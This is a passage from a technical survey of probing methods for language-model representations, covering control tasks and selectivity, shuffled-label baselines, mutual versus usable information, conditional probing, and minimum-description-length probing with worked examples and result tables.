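| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The first layer has higher accuracy, but the second has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher only because it is closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify words and use what it has memorised about them. The second layer's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from its lower control accuracy. This shows that word identity is harder to extract from that layer, but not which layer represents part of speech better. The companion essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says the result "merely reopens the question."

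Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained network. The multi-layer probe tags parts of speech no more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on the second layer, even though its accuracy on the random labels is 10 points lower there. This is fairly good evidence that the second layer has part-of-speech features that the untrained network lacks. On dependency edges, accuracy alone separates ELMo from the untrained network. The bilinear probe is no longer more selective on the second layer than on the first, with a selectivity of 6.2 on the second and 6.7 on the first.

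The same table shows that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised this as an objection. They probed GPT-2, a language model, by training a prefix of 200 vectors for the input so that the model itself outputs the tag. On the control task the prefix reached 74.5%, compared with 69.6% for a multi-layer probe and 48.8% for a linear one, which made it the least selective of the three. But when they reset GPT-2's weights at random, the prefix barely beat guessing the most common tag on the real task, while both probes did far better, so the prefix was the most selective by this comparison.

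Li and colleagues ran the control task on the reset GPT-2, and accuracy fell to 7.7% for the prefix, 45.7% for the multi-layer probe and 35.8% for the linear one. The fall shows that control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang had at least partly recognised this, since they compare probes to craftspeople whose results also depend on their materials. With ELMo, the untrained network made memorisation easier, but resetting GPT-2 made it harder. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues also randomised the word vectors and trained each probe for only one pass through the data.

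### Shuffled labels are a different control

Many papers run a simpler check, in which they shuffle the labels across individual examples and train the probe again. "Running" might then be a determiner in one sentence and an adverb in the next. In a control task, the label of "running" in the training sentences determines its label in the test sentences. With shuffled labels, nothing in the training data helps to predict a test label, and held-out accuracy stays at chance however large the probe is. For three equally common classes, with $\hat y$ the probe's prediction and $\tilde y$ the random label,

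$$P(\hat y = \tilde y) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\hat y = k)\,P(\tilde y = k) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\hat y = k) = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Test accuracy on random labels is a poor measure of capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1.6 million weights on random labels from ten classes. It fitted 100% of the training labels and got 9.78% of the test labels right. The test score alone would not distinguish this network from a probe unable to memorise anything. Training accuracy on shuffled labels does depend on capacity, and Pareto probing uses it as a measure of complexity.

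Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) report a control of this kind in *Knowing Before Answering*. They train linear probes on 16 language models to predict whether a set of retrieved documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contains conflicting answers. Accuracy is between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averages 0.332 with shuffled ones. They take the difference as evidence that the probe isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes." The result does show that the vectors are related to the real labels, and it makes procedural errors such as test labels leaking into training unlikely. But it can't show that the probe lacks the capacity to separate arbitrary classes, because a probe with a million weights would also have scored about 0.33 on shuffled labels. Another baseline in the paper is more informative. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the question and documents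 reached 0.356, so simple differences in wording do not explain the probe's score.

Papers often present shuffled labels as Hewitt and Liang's method. Barez and colleagues define a control task as random labels for "inputs", without requiring that a repeated word keep its label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer and attributes any above-chance accuracy to probe capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels across whole sequences and reports the result as selectivity. Its control accuracies are between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where the baseline is 0.5, so selectivity calculated this way is just accuracy minus chance. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, also calls random labels a control task, but uses them for something they can detect, a leak in the procedure. Braun writes that if a probe does better than chance on random labels,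 there is a leak, usually in how the procedure scales the data or splits it into folds.

### What control tasks leave out

Control tasks measure only how well a probe can memorise word types, which is one way it can learn a task by itself. A probe might also memorise arrangements of words, as Zhang and Bowman think happens with untrained encoders. Control-task labels never depend on combinations of words, so the task doesn't measure a probe's capacity to learn labels that do.

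When the real task depends mostly on context, selectivity can be negative even if the encoder represents the property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points in training. Selectivity was negative throughout for a word's depth in the sentence's tree and the length of its dependency link. Word identity is easy to read from the vectors but is little help in predicting either property, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, which suggests that changes in selectivity can be informative even when it is negative.

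A control task also needs units that occur in both the training and the test data. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues probed for statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence appearing in both sets. The control probe couldn't predict the test labels and its $R^2$ was negative, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for how often a letter occurs in a word, omits control tasks because none of its test words occur in training. Memorising words therefore can't help on the real task either. Where such a split is possible, it is a better safeguard than a control task because it prevents this kind of memorisation rather than estimating its possible extent.

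The repeating unit can also be a position rather than a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict success or failure. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by identifying a vector's position. One control therefore gives every vector at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the vectors and their labels. To choose the unit, the researcher has to guess beforehand what the probe might exploit.

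Finally, selectivity doesn't determine which probe to use. Hewitt and Liang had to search through settings, and found that no method of limiting a probe worked across a broad range of settings. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity isn't enough, because a poor probe with 60% on the real task and 20% on the control would be more selective than every probe in their results. On dependency edges, the most accurate probe they tabulate reaches 94.7% with a selectivity of 1.3, and the most selective reaches 90.4% with 16.7. They suspect that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, which would be a reason to prefer the less selective probe. Description length, which researchers have also measured on control tasks, was partly meant to avoid this search.

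## The case against limiting probes, and usable information

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat a probe's score as an estimate of mutual information. Their argument also implies that a trained encoder usually contains no more information about grammar than an untrained one, which makes mutual information a strange thing to measure. The main reply is to measure only the information that a limited set of probes can extract.

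### The argument for the best probe

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$, such as a word's part of speech, and a representation $R$, it is

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the lowest cross-entropy anyone could reach by guessing from the labels' frequencies alone. $H(Y \mid R)$ is the lowest anyone could reach from the representation, with no limit on the method. A trained probe gives probabilities $q$ that differ somewhat from the true probabilities $p$, so it does worse than this limit:

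$$\text{cross-entropy of the probe} = H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is never negative, so subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For English part of speech, with 16 tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimate an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT's vectors has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits.

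The argument then has four steps:

1. Probing aims to find out how much information a representation contains about a property, and mutual information is the natural measure of that.
2. Every probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
3. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.
4. Researchers should therefore choose that probe, whatever its size.

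On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. A probe can't extract information that the vector lacks, and learning the task means bringing $q$ closer to $p$. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since learning the words of a language is largely memorisation. They accept that a linear probe does better on ELMo's second layer than on its non-contextual word vectors, but say this shows at most that the second layer may make the information more accessible.

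Steps 2 and 3 are mathematically sound, apart from the error that comes from a finite test set. The dispute is about step 1.

### Why training adds no mutual information

The data processing inequality states that no function of a variable can contain more information about $Y$ than the variable itself. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so $I(Y;R) \le I(Y;S)$. Now assume that every word in every sentence gets a different vector. The vector then identifies its sentence and position, so some function recovers them from it, even if nobody knows how to compute that function. Applying the inequality to this function gives $I(Y;S) \le I(Y;R)$, and together the two results give

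$$I(Y;R) = I(Y;S).$$

Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would almost never coincide. (They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

Later work supports them for a large class of models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a result about decoder-only transformers, which read from left to right. Different texts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof requires smooth components, and rounding the numbers to low precision can break the guarantee. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two texts with the same vector.

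In a left-to-right model, a word's vector can be "lossless" only for the words read so far. Supertags also depend on later words, so the vector can contain less information about them than the full sentence does, as in Zhang and Bowman's left-to-right model.

The equation also holds for an untrained encoder that loses none of its input. Its vectors contain exactly as much information about part of speech, supertags or anything else that depends on the sentence as those of a lossless trained encoder. If both encoders are lossless, the 20-point gap that Zhang and Bowman found with 1% of the labels doesn't reflect a difference in mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations."

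### Information gain in eleven languages

They nevertheless propose a baseline. A control task changes the labels, while their control function changes the vectors. It replaces the contextual vector of "running" with a vector that depends only on the word type, such as its fastText vector or a one-hot vector. The information gain is

$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R),$$

where $c$ is the control function. The gain can't be negative, because $c(R)$ is a function of $R$. For a lossless encoder and a control that preserves word identity, it equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself. Like the mutual information, it is then the same for every such encoder.

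To estimate the gain, Pimentel and colleagues subtracted the cross-entropy of a probe on BERT from that of a probe on the control vectors. They tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 multi-layer probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives cross-entropies and gains in bits for six of the languages, with fastText as the control.

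| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency arc labels: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

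On part-of-speech tagging, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency arc labels it did better in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was about 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor task for studying contextual vectors.

The percentages understate BERT's contribution because they divide by the full entropy, which includes the information that word types already supply. For English arc labels, the full entropy is 4.48 bits. FastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty, and BERT removed more than half of that.

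The negative gains are harder to reconcile with step 1. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, so the Finnish probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.06 bits, apart from sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues blame limited training data, though the Finnish probe had about 163,000 training words. They say the result shows that "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition, which they leave to later work. In *Pareto Probing*, three of the same researchers and Saphra agree that probing for mutual information is "nonsensical" as a way to study representations.

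### Whether gain and selectivity pick the same probes

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two sides of this dispute would choose similar probes. They first defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy by noting that a probe's cross-entropy equals $H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so it can be low because the representation has a lot of information about $Y$ or because the probe fits well. This is true, but it doesn't answer Pimentel and colleagues, since even a perfect fit can't bring the cross-entropy below $H(Y) - I(Y;R)$.

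Their comparison of the two criteria is more interesting. They express selectivity as a difference in cross-entropy, control task minus real task. Up to a constant, this difference equals the mutual information minus an error,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}},$$

where each term measures how badly a probe fits its task. The estimated information gain differs from the true gain by an error of the same form, with $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ now measured on the control vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the criteria are equivalent, given three assumptions:

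- Selectivity uses cross-entropy, although Hewitt and Liang used accuracy.
- The controls are perfectly random, so the random labels are independent of the vectors and the control vectors are independent of the labels.
- Probes with the same settings fit the real task equally well in both experiments.

The second assumption holds for neither original method. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the label depends on the word type, which the vectors identify, and probes predicted it with up to 94% accuracy. The other method's control, English fastText vectors, contains at least 3.2 bits about the part of speech. $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ therefore measures how badly a probe memorises random labels in the first method and how badly it extracts part-of-speech information from fastText vectors in the second. Changing the probe's settings may not affect both errors in the same way.

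Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both selectivity and gain, using multilingual BERT and part-of-speech tagging. Some rules of thumb held for both criteria, for example that smaller probes are usually better and that a little weight decay helps. But the rank correlations between the two were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This suggests that the criteria mostly rank probes differently. Zhu and Rudzicz call them highly correlated because these figures are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, but those are only 0.06 to 0.18, which is a very low standard.

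The formula for $\Delta$ is still useful because it shows why probes on two lossless encoders can score differently. The encoders have the same mutual information with the labels, so any difference in the probes' expected scores must come from the KL terms. Both papers treat these terms as estimation error, but they are the only part of the expected score that can depend on how a lossless encoder was trained.

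### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this dependence on the probe part of the definition. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and ask how well the best of them can do:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big].$$

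Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label, and inf (the infimum) is the lowest average that members of the family can reach or approach. Usable information, also called V-information, is the improvement over having no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R).$$

The family must also include predictors that ignore their input and give the same probabilities every time. A linear probe with an added constant for each tag can do this by setting all its other weights to zero. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed error variance, usable information is proportional to $R^2$.

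Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone who knows the public key can recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But an ordinary text classifier can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption greatly increases the information the classifier can use.

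The proof of the data processing inequality breaks down when probes are limited, because a probe combined with a layer may not be an allowed probe. Suppose that a layer computes $c(R)$ and a probe $f$ reads the result. The combined function $f(c(R))$ is also a way of reading $R$, so if every function is allowed, anything $f$ can extract after the layer could already be extracted before it. If only linear functions are allowed and the layer is nonlinear, the combined function is usually nonlinear, so a linear probe may extract information from $c(R)$ that no linear probe could extract from $R$.

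Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply the idea of usable information to Pimentel and colleagues' argument in *Conditional probing*. A code that gives every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but is of little use for prediction. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but conclude that probing should not estimate mutual information. Ordinary probing already estimates usable information when its results are measured in cross-entropy, because training searches the probe family for the best predictor and the test set measures how well that predictor does.

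*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to the training of large language models. Training can increase the usable information that a model's state carries about the right answer while leaving the mutual information about the same. If a maths problem has a single correct answer, the question already determines that answer, so training can't add mutual information about it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training data. One example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has no more entropy than the seed, but an observer with limited computing power can't distinguish it from a fully random string of the same length.

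### An example with XOR

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The representation is the pair $(a, b)$. It determines $Y$, and $Y$ is a fair coin flip, so the mutual information between the representation and $Y$ is 1 bit.

A linear probe gives $Y = 1$ log-odds of

$$s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + w_0.$$

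Whatever the weights, $s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$. The average log-odds, $m$, are thus the same for the two cases where $Y = 0$ as for the two where $Y = 1$. Because the function $\log_2(1 + e^s)$ is convex, the probe's cross-entropy is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \log_2(1+e^{-m})\big] \ge 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Setting all the weights to zero gives a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit, which is no better than guessing without the input, so the usable information is 0 bits. A linear boundary that predicts 1 unless both flips are 0 still reaches 75% accuracy, because it gets three of the four cases right. But its cross-entropy is at least 1 bit, because its loss on the wrong case exceeds 1 bit by at least the combined amount that its losses on the other three fall below 1 bit.

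Now suppose the encoder adds a third coordinate, $x = a \text{ XOR } b$. A linear probe can ignore the first two coordinates and use log-odds of $k(2x - 1)$. Its cross-entropy is $\log_2(1 + e^{-k})$, which is below 0.0001 bits at $k = 10$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows. The usable information therefore rises to the full bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit because the new coordinate is a function of the other two.

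For a multi-layer probe, the third coordinate adds nothing. If $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, as before, then $g(a - b) + g(b - a)$ equals $a \text{ XOR } b$, so two hidden units are enough to extract the full bit from $(a, b)$. Whether the encoder's third coordinate is useful therefore depends on the probe family.

Linear probes sometimes find such coordinates in language models, even when the model has no obvious use for them. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* includes attempts to replicate one such finding. In one attempt, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each of two features, whether a text begins with "Alice" and whether a product review is positive, but reached at most 75% on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% without an XOR coordinate, as in the example above. One commenter suggests that XORs become readable through interference,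 because the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. If that is right, a linear probe can extract information that the network made usable only by accident.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score can hide information that only the representation provides, a flaw that Hewitt and colleagues set out to correct. Suppose the label consists of two independent coin flips, and a linear probe can read only the first from the baseline $B$ and only the second from the representation $R$. Each has 1 bit of usable information, so the difference is zero, although $R$ provides a bit that $B$ lacks. The difference would even be negative for a representation that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, because most words are unambiguous and a word vector would score higher.

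Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives $B$ joined to $R$, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R).$$

In the coin example, the two probes extract 2 bits and 1 bit, so the result is 1 bit. A probe that also receives $R$ can always ignore it, so this quantity can be negative only through errors in training or estimation, unlike the estimated gains for Finnish or Turkish. Information gain is a conditional quantity in theory, because a lossless $R$ already contains the word's identity. In practice, it is estimated by subtracting the scores of two separate probes, and the probe on $R$ may fail to extract that identity.

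Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, with its non-contextual word vectors as the baseline. The table gives usable information in bits.

| Property | Baseline subtracted: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency arc labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
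| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditional probing largely settles the question that control tasks had reopened about ELMo's two layers. The first layer still has more usable information about part of speech, but the gap between the layers halves with the 17 tags and shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 bits with the more detailed tags. Most of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT with 12 layers, simple subtraction makes part-of-speech information seem to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information available from the word vectors decays this way, while the remainder persists much deeper.

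The sentiment row shows a small sign of estimation error. Adding $B$ to the probe's input can't reduce what the best linear probe extracts, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one. But for the first layer, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits and the subtracted one is 0.18, so differences of 0.01 bits elsewhere in the table are too small to rely on.

The results of conditional probing still depend on the probe family. In the XOR example, with $a$ as the baseline and $b$ as the representation, a linear probe finds 0 bits and a multi-layer probe finds 1.

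### What justifies a family

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property, and don't claim that any family is the correct one. They say researchers should choose for "theory-external reasons" rather than by comparing scores. One such hypothesis is that a syntax tree appears in the vectors as squared distances between words after a linear transformation. A good score from a probe built on that hypothesis supports a specific claim about structure, which a good score from a large multi-layer probe could not.

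A more general reason to use linear probes is that a neuron in the next layer can respond to a linearly represented feature in a single step, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out. A linear probe does roughly what that neuron does before its nonlinearity, so linear usable information measures what one neuron could use immediately. This is a better argument than simplicity alone, but a network has many neurons and layers. Two neurons can compute XOR, so a researcher who wants to know what the whole next layer can use has a reason to allow hidden units in the probe.

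Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover those strengths. A linear probe can fail on a feature that the network stores as a direction, because other active features can interfere with the probe. With $m$ possible features and at most $k$ active at once, nonlinear decoding needs only on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ neurons, while linear decoding needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the first requirement and nearly quadruples the second. A similar bound holds for linear classifiers of yes-or-no features.

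Small families also have a statistical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample, and the bound is tighter for simpler families. For typical families, quadrupling the data halves the bound. A simpler family makes the estimate more reliable, but that doesn't show it is the right family for the researcher's question.

Even a well-chosen probe family needs careful description. A linear probe on vectors of 768 numbers draws from a different set of functions than one on vectors of 1,000, so comparing encoders of different widths also changes the probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the amount of usable information depends on the predictor's inductive biases (the solutions it tends to favour) as well as on what it can express.

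Usable information also ignores how hard it is to find the best probe in a family, because its definition compares the best predictors however many labelled examples they take to learn. A linear probe on one-hot vectors has a separate weight for each pair of word and tag, so words' usual tags count as usable information even if the probe has to memorise them word by word. Zhang and Bowman found that the gap between trained and untrained encoders shrank as the probe got more labels. Usable information corresponds to unlimited labels, where the gap may be smaller still. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that usable information ignores the difficulty of learning, and regard codelength, which includes it, as a complement.

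## How description length is measured

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys the statistical theory that has grown out of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies the principle to probing by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. Two representations can give the same final accuracy but different codelengths, because a probe may need more labels or more precise weights to reach that accuracy with one than with the other.

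### Sending labels with a shared probe

Voita and Titov use a standard story from information theory. Alice has the representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, while Bob has only the representations. Without a probe, Alice can send the labels with a uniform code, which uses the same number of bits for each of the $K$ classes. The total cost is

$$L_{\text{unif}} = n \log_2 K.$$

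For the Penn Treebank's usual training set, with 950,028 words and 45 tags, this comes to about 5.2 million bits.

If Alice and Bob already share a trained probe $p$, she can use shorter messages for the labels that have a high probability under it. The labels then cost

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

which is the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by $n$. If the probe gives VBG a probability of 0.9 for "running", sending that tag costs 0.15 bits. No single message can be that short, but Alice can encode all the labels together, and rounding then adds at most one bit to the whole sequence.

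Compression is the cost of the uniform code divided by the codelength $L$ actually achieved:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}.$$

A compression of 1 is no better than the uniform code, and higher is better. Voita and Titov took their codes from Blier and Ollivier (2018), who report the inverse ratio in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, so their best ratio of 0.27 on a set of image labels is a compression of about 3.7. A compression slightly above 1 doesn't show that the representations helped. With the 16 English tags that Pimentel and colleagues used, the uniform code uses 4 bits per word and a code based on the tags' frequencies uses 3.61, which gives a compression of 1.1 without the representations.

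### The cost of the probe

Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the description length must include the bits needed to send it. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised the labels would seem to compress them. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier that fitted random labels perfectly, so anyone who had its weights could recover the labels with almost no further bits. But Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that random labels are essentially incompressible. There are $K^n$ ways to label the data and far too few short messages to give each labelling its own. Any code that Alice and Bob fix in advance has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving more than 11 bits on uniformly random labels, however many labels there are. Any larger saving on the labels must therefore be offset by the bits needed to send the weights.

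The labels of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are compressible, because only a word's first occurrence is unpredictable.

The most direct way to include the probe is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the weights and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L(\theta)$ for the bits needed to send them. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a linear part-of-speech probe on BERT costs 1.1 million bits. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units costs 26 million, or five times as much as sending every tag in the training set with the uniform code.

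Most of those bits are wasted, because the last binary digits of a weight barely affect the predictions. In simple statistical models, each parameter adds only about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, since $n$ examples determine it only to within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the Penn Treebank's 950,028 words, that is about 10 bits per parameter. Blier and Ollivier note that several codes give this figure in theory, but that neural networks violate the assumptions behind it. Researchers therefore have to compute a codelength for each probe. Voita and Titov do this with an online code, which never sends the weights, and a variational code, which sends them only as precisely as is needed to predict the labels.

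### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, starts from the chain rule of probability. Given the representations, the probability of the whole sequence of labels is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns the product into a sum of prediction losses. Any method that predicts each label from the earlier ones therefore defines a code for all of them, an insight that Grünwald and Roos credit to Rissanen and Philip Dawid in 1984. For a probe, the procedure is:

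1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its learning algorithm and a random seed. They also divide the labels into blocks that end at $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code, at a cost of $n_1 \log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both of them train a probe on those $n_1$ labels. They have the same data and the same seed, so they get the same probe, $p_1$.
4. Alice uses $p_1$ to send the second block.
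5. They train a new probe, $p_2$, on all $n_2$ labels sent so far, use it for the third block, and continue until Bob has every label.

The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j).$$

Alice never sends a weight, but Bob can train the final probe himself once he has all the labels.

Voita and Titov divide the data into eleven blocks. The first ends after 0.1% of the dataset, and each later block ends about twice as far in as the one before it, until the last reaches the end. On the Penn Treebank, the first block has about 950 words and takes about 5,200 bits to encode. The last of the ten probes trains on the first half of the data and encodes the second half. The ten training sets together are about as large as the full dataset, so one pass through all of them takes little more computation than one pass of ordinary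 training.

Retraining after every label would give the exact cumulative loss, but it would require training almost a million probes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) also uses blocks that grow exponentially, because loss tends to change steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training data. A hundred extra labels change the loss much more for a probe trained on 100 labels than for one trained on 100,000.

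### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose there are 1,000 labels in four classes, and the blocks end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The uniform code uses 2 bits per label, so the first block takes 200 bits for any representation. The table compares two representations, A and B, with the same kind of probe.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | A: bits per label | A: bits for the block | B: bits per label | B: bits for the block |
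|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None (uniform code) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | | 430 | | 680 |

The uniform code for all 1,000 labels takes 2,000 bits, so compression is about 4.7 for A and 2.9 for B. A researcher who compared only the last probes would find a loss of 0.2 bits per label for both and might conclude that the representations are equally good. The 250-bit difference in code length comes entirely from the second and third blocks, where the probe on B is still learning what the probe on A has mostly learned from its first 100 labels.

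Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, found a similar pattern in a real experiment. They superimposed three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of each image, and labelled the image with the red digit. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that saw only the red channel and networks that saw all three did about equally well on held-out images. But the red-only networks gave a description about 430 bits shorter, because the others needed hundreds of extra bits for roughly the first 2,000 examples, while they learned to ignore the green and blue channels.

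### The area under the learning curve

The online codelength is the area under a graph of the probe's loss per label against the number of labels it has trained on. Each block adds a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is their average loss. Zhang and Bowman's scores with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels are three points on a similar curve, although they measured accuracy. The online code adds up the loss along the whole curve, so a researcher doesn't have to pick one amount of data at which to compare encoders. The total still depends on the size of the dataset, which determines where the curve ends.

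The area also includes what mutual information leaves out, the KL term in a probe's expected cross-entropy. If the labels arrive in random order, the expected codelength is

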